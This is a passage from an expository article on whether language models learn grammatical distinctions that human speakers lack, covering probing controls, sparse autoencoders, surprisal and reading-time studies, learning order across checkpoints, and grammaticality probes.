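Changing a latent may have no effect because another latent duplicates its function. Pythia-70M has two routes for distant agreement, one directly from the subject to the last word and one through the word after the subject. It also has pairs of latents that behave almost identically, although Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some of these unnecessarily. If either of two latents is enough to produce a plural verb, both would look unused when tested one at a time.

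Eight latents can be combined in 255 ways, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Changing them all together first makes more sense. If the verb stays the same, none of them is needed for that prediction. If the verb changes, the researcher can restore the latents a few at a time.

Transfer can also look better than it should because, as Kumon and Yanaka (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, different parts of a model may produce similar embeddings. An intervention on the embedding then works for both. They instead copied the outputs of individual components from one prompt into another. In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads were important across seven constructions with gaps. They found no such common set across the contexts that allow words like "any" and "ever", which include questions and clauses with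 "no" or "if". This division might be peculiar to the model, but linguists also disagree about whether one rule covers all these contexts.

### Unnatural internal states

An intervention can put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Giving a latent the value it had in a matched prompt keeps that value realistic, but its combination with the other latents may still not occur in real text. For example, removing one plural signal from "men" and leaving the others produces an embedding that belongs to no English word, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally processes language.

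Random changes of the same kind help show how much of an effect is mere disruption. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed 1,024 latents, one at a time, from part of an attention head that carried plural information to the last word. About 11.0% of these removals cut the connection by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals of random directions, so they abandoned that part of the analysis. Without the comparison, over 100 latents would have appeared important.

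### Different words instead of different grammar

Kumon and Yanaka compared fitted directions with their own method, which copies the outputs of components, on sentences that shared no vocabulary with the training set. Fitted directions gave results that varied greatly with the vocabulary, while copying gave consistent results. In the multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues kept the prompts but changed the possible next words, for instance from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have". Transfer still exceeded the unrelated-word control in all 12 comparisons for verb agreement, but in only 4 of 12 for constructions with a gap. They had fewer languages to compare for constructions with a gap.

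The same problem could affect the transitive clauses if group A contains mostly verbs like "praise" and group B mostly verbs like "cut". The researcher should therefore also divide the verbs at random into two sets and measure transfer between those. If transfer falls to 40% both between the random sets and between A and B, the change of verbs is enough to explain the failure. If it stays at 90% between the random sets, the failure between A and B needs another explanation.

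## What such distinctions imply about unknown model knowledge

A model could pass every existing test of English grammar and still draw thousands of distinctions that no test covers. This is plausible because models are trained on far more text than any person encounters and retain more of it. However, a model could retain more text without having more grammatical categories than speakers do.

### What reading times suggest about memory

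Dunn and Eida cite research on reading as one reason to expect extra constructions. People read unexpected words more slowly. Researchers predict reading times from a word's surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a language model gave the word. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting text also predicted reading times better. Then Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in two families of models, GPT-Neo and OPT. The larger models' surprisal for names was too low to match people's reading times, and Oh and Schuler suspected that these models had memorised sequences from their training text.

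*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that the mismatch between models and human readers is strongest on the rarest words. Models learn these words late in training, and larger models learn them more accurately. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that most models match readers best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than the 300 billion used to train the Pythia models.

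In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) compare the 15 trillion words in Llama 3's training text with the at most 100 million words an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. Their main examples are facts, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, but they suspect models also store idioms and set phrases from many more dialects and registers than any one person knows.

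An idiom is a construction, so a model that knows more idioms than a given speaker would be over-learning in a sense, but the extra idioms still come from human writers. In Dunn and Eida's invented example, 20,000 extra constructions brought the model's precision down to 31%. If those constructions all came from other English speakers, precision would still be 31% when measured against the one speaker in the example, but 100% when measured against English speakers as a whole. A good memory for other people's idioms is therefore only weak evidence that a model has a hidden division of the passives that no speaker draws.

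Memory may not be the cause of the mismatch. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times depend mostly on how common a word is and which word comes just before it. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, probably before the reader has worked out how everything so far fits together. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, surprisal based on frequency or on one previous word generally matched reading times better than surprisal based on two to four previous words. The Pythia models matched readers best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled these simple statistics. If Michaelov and Levy are right, readers could know every pattern that a large model knows but not use most of them while looking at a word.

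*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) also counts against the memorisation explanation. Models whose memory of earlier words faded learned language better but predicted reading times worse, even with human-scale training text. Memorisation should have made the models underestimate how long people spend on rare words, but the study found no evidence that this explained the poorer match. In October, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) still listed both excessive knowledge of rare words and simple word statistics as possible explanations.

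Varying the amount of training text is a more direct way to look for over-learning. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, tested models trained on only 10 or 100 million words. The best one learned the pattern in "day upon day" well enough to give a hidden noun an average probability of 81%, even in phrases that never occurred in its training text. But it could barely tell whether a possible idiom was meant figuratively or literally, scoring 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on roughly 30 billion words, scored 0.69. So a human-sized amount of text seems to be enough for some quite abstract patterns, while rarer idioms need more. If model-only distinctions also come from excess text, the same search should find fewer of them in the models trained on less text than in RoBERTa, but nobody seems to have tested this.

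### When over-fine categories would appear

A model could over-learn in two ways. It might memorise individual examples first and never fully merge them into general categories, or it might learn the general categories first and then keep dividing them. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) provides evidence that GPT-2 small learns the general categories first.

The researchers examined the model's predictions after phrases like "gave … to the" and "went … to the" at 450 saved checkpoints. For each verb, they averaged these predictions over many sentences, then measured how much the averages differed between verbs. "Give" and "sell" belong to a class whose "to" introduces a recipient, while "go" and "walk" belong to one whose "to" introduces a destination. The two classes began to separate about 50 training steps before verbs of the same class began to differ from each other.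 For another pair of classes, represented by "speak with" and "spray with", differences between classes and within them appeared at the same time. A simple learner that only counted neighbouring words showed the reverse order, with individual verbs diverging first and becoming more alike later, as it saw more text.

The difference between the "give" and "go" classes peaked at step 3,000 of 400,000, but verbs within each class kept diverging until the end of training. So if models over-divide categories, they probably do it late in training, by adding distinctions to generalisations that are already correct. Such a model would pass the standard tests, which check only for the broad category. This prediction is easy to test on Pythia, because its developers published checkpoints from throughout training. If Pythia splits the passives through late subdivision, the split should appear after the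 model has learned to tell passives from active clauses, and should grow stronger from then on.

Late divergence between verbs isn't enough to show a distinction that only the model draws, because speakers also know that people sell things and grant things to different kinds of recipient. A new category would require several verbs to move away from the rest together, in a way that speakers don't recognise.

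The late timing has an exception. GPT-2 learned relative clauses like "the person that Optimus spoke with" at around step 950, but those like "the person that they sold the land to" only at around step 1,900. In between, it treated relative clauses differently depending on the class of verb, which adult English speakers don't do. A search at an early checkpoint could find splits like this that further training removes.

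Jian and Manning tested one small model in one language, though they found the same order of learning in three training runs. Their results concern that order, so they can't show how many over-fine categories a model has at the end of training.

### Whether probing can support a linguistic analysis

Dunn and Eida conclude that linguists can't yet use probing results to support their analyses. Their own high scores don't show how often a probe would confirm a linguist's mistake, because k-means made the splits from the same embeddings that the classifier read. But the value of a positive result depends on exactly this. Suppose that half of the analyses linguists propose are right, and that a probe confirms 90% of the right ones:

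| Share of wrong analyses that the probe also confirms | Chance that a confirmed analysis is right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |

The experiment is worthless in the last row but good evidence in the first, even if the model has 20,000 extra constructions, because linguists' mistakes would rarely coincide with them. Nobody seems to have measured the share for real hypotheses. A researcher could estimate it by collecting analyses that linguists proposed and later abandoned, and running the usual probes on them.

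Some recent work uses no trained classifier. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) hid one word of a sentence from RoBERTa and recorded the probability it gave to the original word. In "It was so big that it fell over", where the size causes the fall, the hidden word has to be "so". In "I was so happy that I was freed", where being freed causes the happiness, "very" would also fit. A cutoff of 0.78 on the probability of "so" correctly sorted 272 of 277 sentences (98.2%), compared with 68% to 87% for trained probes in earlier work.

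They also measured how much the prediction for one word changes when a second word is hidden too:

*a* = JSD(prediction with word *i* hidden, prediction with words *i* and *j* hidden)

In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", the second "that" introduces the result, and it affected "so" more than the first "that" did. The "that" introducing the result had the largest effect in all 31 test sentences of this type.

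This method answers the worry about false discoveries well. It trains no classifier, so the result can't come from a classifier's flexibility, and it measures the model's own predictions. A proposed construction can also fail the test. For instance, the model gave the hidden "at" in "He kicked at the ball" a low probability, although linguists recognise that construction.

The method helped correct some of the linguists' labels. At first it seemed to get 11 sentences wrong, but a review found that three of them had the wrong label and three were not valid examples. In a standard test, all 11 would have counted as the model's errors. But if the review covered only the apparent errors, wrong labels that agreed with the method would have gone unnoticed. The corrections make little difference to the result, since the method is right on 266 of 277 sentences (96%) even if all 11 count as errors.

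This method can't find unknown constructions on its own, though. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hardware" and "hammer" strongly affect each other because their meanings are related, though no construction links them. The band name Green Day shows the opposite problem. The model can't predict the name without a clue such as "band", but if the sentence also contains "concert", hiding "band" makes hardly any difference. Rozner and colleagues conclude that a strong effect is neither sufficient nor necessary for a construction, and they doubt that such methods could recover a model's full set of constructions. All the constructions they tested came from the existing literature.

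### Grammaticality as a test case

Two studies from 2026 look for a broader distinction, between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, that is separate from how probable the sentences are. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe did better than the models' own probabilities on sets of sentences that people had judged. It did worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as a detector of grammar should. Its scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with probability (0.09 to 0.47).

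In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used an even simpler probe on 25 models. It subtracts the average embedding of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and classifies new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. To rule out probability as the explanation, they fitted the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

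They also guarded against false discoveries. A probe counted as successful only if it did significantly better than probes fitted on shuffled labels, and by at least five points. As a further control, they fitted probes at the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical, where there was no error to detect yet, and found only noise. The same control would work for a candidate split of the passives. If a classifier can already predict the cluster from the words before "was arrested", the split probably reflects topic or style.

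So both studies give good reasons to believe that the models make this distinction. They provide much less evidence about distinctions that only the models make, because people supplied the category. If a model drew its own boundary and put some good sentences on the wrong side, both studies would count those as probe errors. Those errors might be worth searching. If the probes of several models all rejected the same group of ordinary sentences, that group would be a candidate for a model-only distinction, though the rejections might also come from a weakness that the probes share.

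Li and Kim add that they have yet to connect this direction to the models' handling of sentence structure, which would take interventions.

### What models can tell linguists anyway

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend language models as evidence about language, though not as a replacement for linguistic theory. They argue that models show how a system with fairly weak, general learning biases can acquire grammatical structure from text. This would still hold if models also learned constructions that human speakers lack. A model that learned 9,000 human constructions and 20,000 others would still show that text contains enough information to learn the 9,000.

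It's harder to explain why people don't draw the extra distinctions that models do. If a model learns nearly every pattern in its text, its success with human constructions reveals little about what makes those constructions special. Linguists have had a similar argument about "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model can be informative without being limited to possible languages, and that people may not be limited to them either. In one experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Futrell and Mahowald are more interested in which languages are harder for models to learn. For grammatical distinctions, the equivalent would be to compare how much text a model needs to learn a human construction with how much it needs to learn an equally frequent construction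 that only models pick up.

This defence doesn't make a particular analysis valid if its probe is bad. Futrell and Mahowald themselves warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there, and they consider causal interventions the most promising approach.

### Why human labels limit the search

A probe can detect only properties related to the labels it is trained on. If a model divided the passives by some property unrelated to length, tense, topic and everything else in the annotation, probes for all the known properties would give the same results as if it made no such division. Adding more labels helps only if one of them happens to be related to that property.

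K-means and sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but people who interpret their output fall back on human categories because the unfamiliar clusters look like noise. Testing a model's output instead of its embeddings doesn't avoid this problem, and it may miss information that the model represents but that barely affects its output. In Li and Kim's smallest models, probabilities separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than a probe did, but in some of the larger ones the probe did better.

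Nobody can say how many model-only distinctions exist. There is no complete list of human constructions to subtract from the model's, and the number of candidates depends on settings such as the size of the autoencoder. It's also unclear when two slightly different distinctions count as the same one.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches found *n*₁ and *n*₂ confirmed distinctions, with *m* in common, the estimated total would be

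*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two searches found 40 and 50 distinctions, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 40 × 50 / 10, or 200. This estimate would probably be too low, because both searches would tend to find the distinctions that account for the most variation. The calculation also requires lists of confirmed distinctions, which don't exist yet.

### How to show that an unfamiliar category is real

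A category can help predict a model's behaviour even if it has no name. A researcher could fix the boundary between the two groups of passives, use it to sort new sentences, and then test whether the sorting predicts something that wasn't used to draw the boundary, such as the model's next-word probabilities. The category should improve on predictions from length, verb and topic alone. This fits the view of linguistic categories that Futrell and Mahowald borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a pattern can be real because it explains and predicts behaviour, even if no single mechanism corresponds to it.

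People might also be able to learn the category. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games. They extracted concepts from its internal states and kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn. Four top grandmasters tried positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions of the same kinds. Four people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of a model's unfamiliar knowledge.

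Grammar has no equivalent of a winning move, so a teaching experiment would need a different measure of success. Speakers could sort passives into the model's two groups, with feedback after each answer, and then sort new passives with different verbs. Other speakers would do the same with a random split. If only the speakers taught the model's split improved, that split would follow some property that people can learn to see. The property might still be length or topic, so the new sentences would have to be balanced for both. The better measure would be whether trained speakers could predict the model's behaviour more accurately than untrained ones. The split might be real even if nobody could learn it, since a model may combine hundreds of small cues, too many for a person to track.

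Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people and models don't share. As a demonstration, they trained new words that made a model's answers longer or more varied. A researcher could likewise train a word for one group of passives, then ask the model to write more of them, which would give linguists as many new examples as they wanted instead of the same 100 sentences. But the training might create the category instead of revealing it, so the researcher should also train a word for a random group. If the model learned both words equally easily, there would be no reason to think it had the category beforehand.
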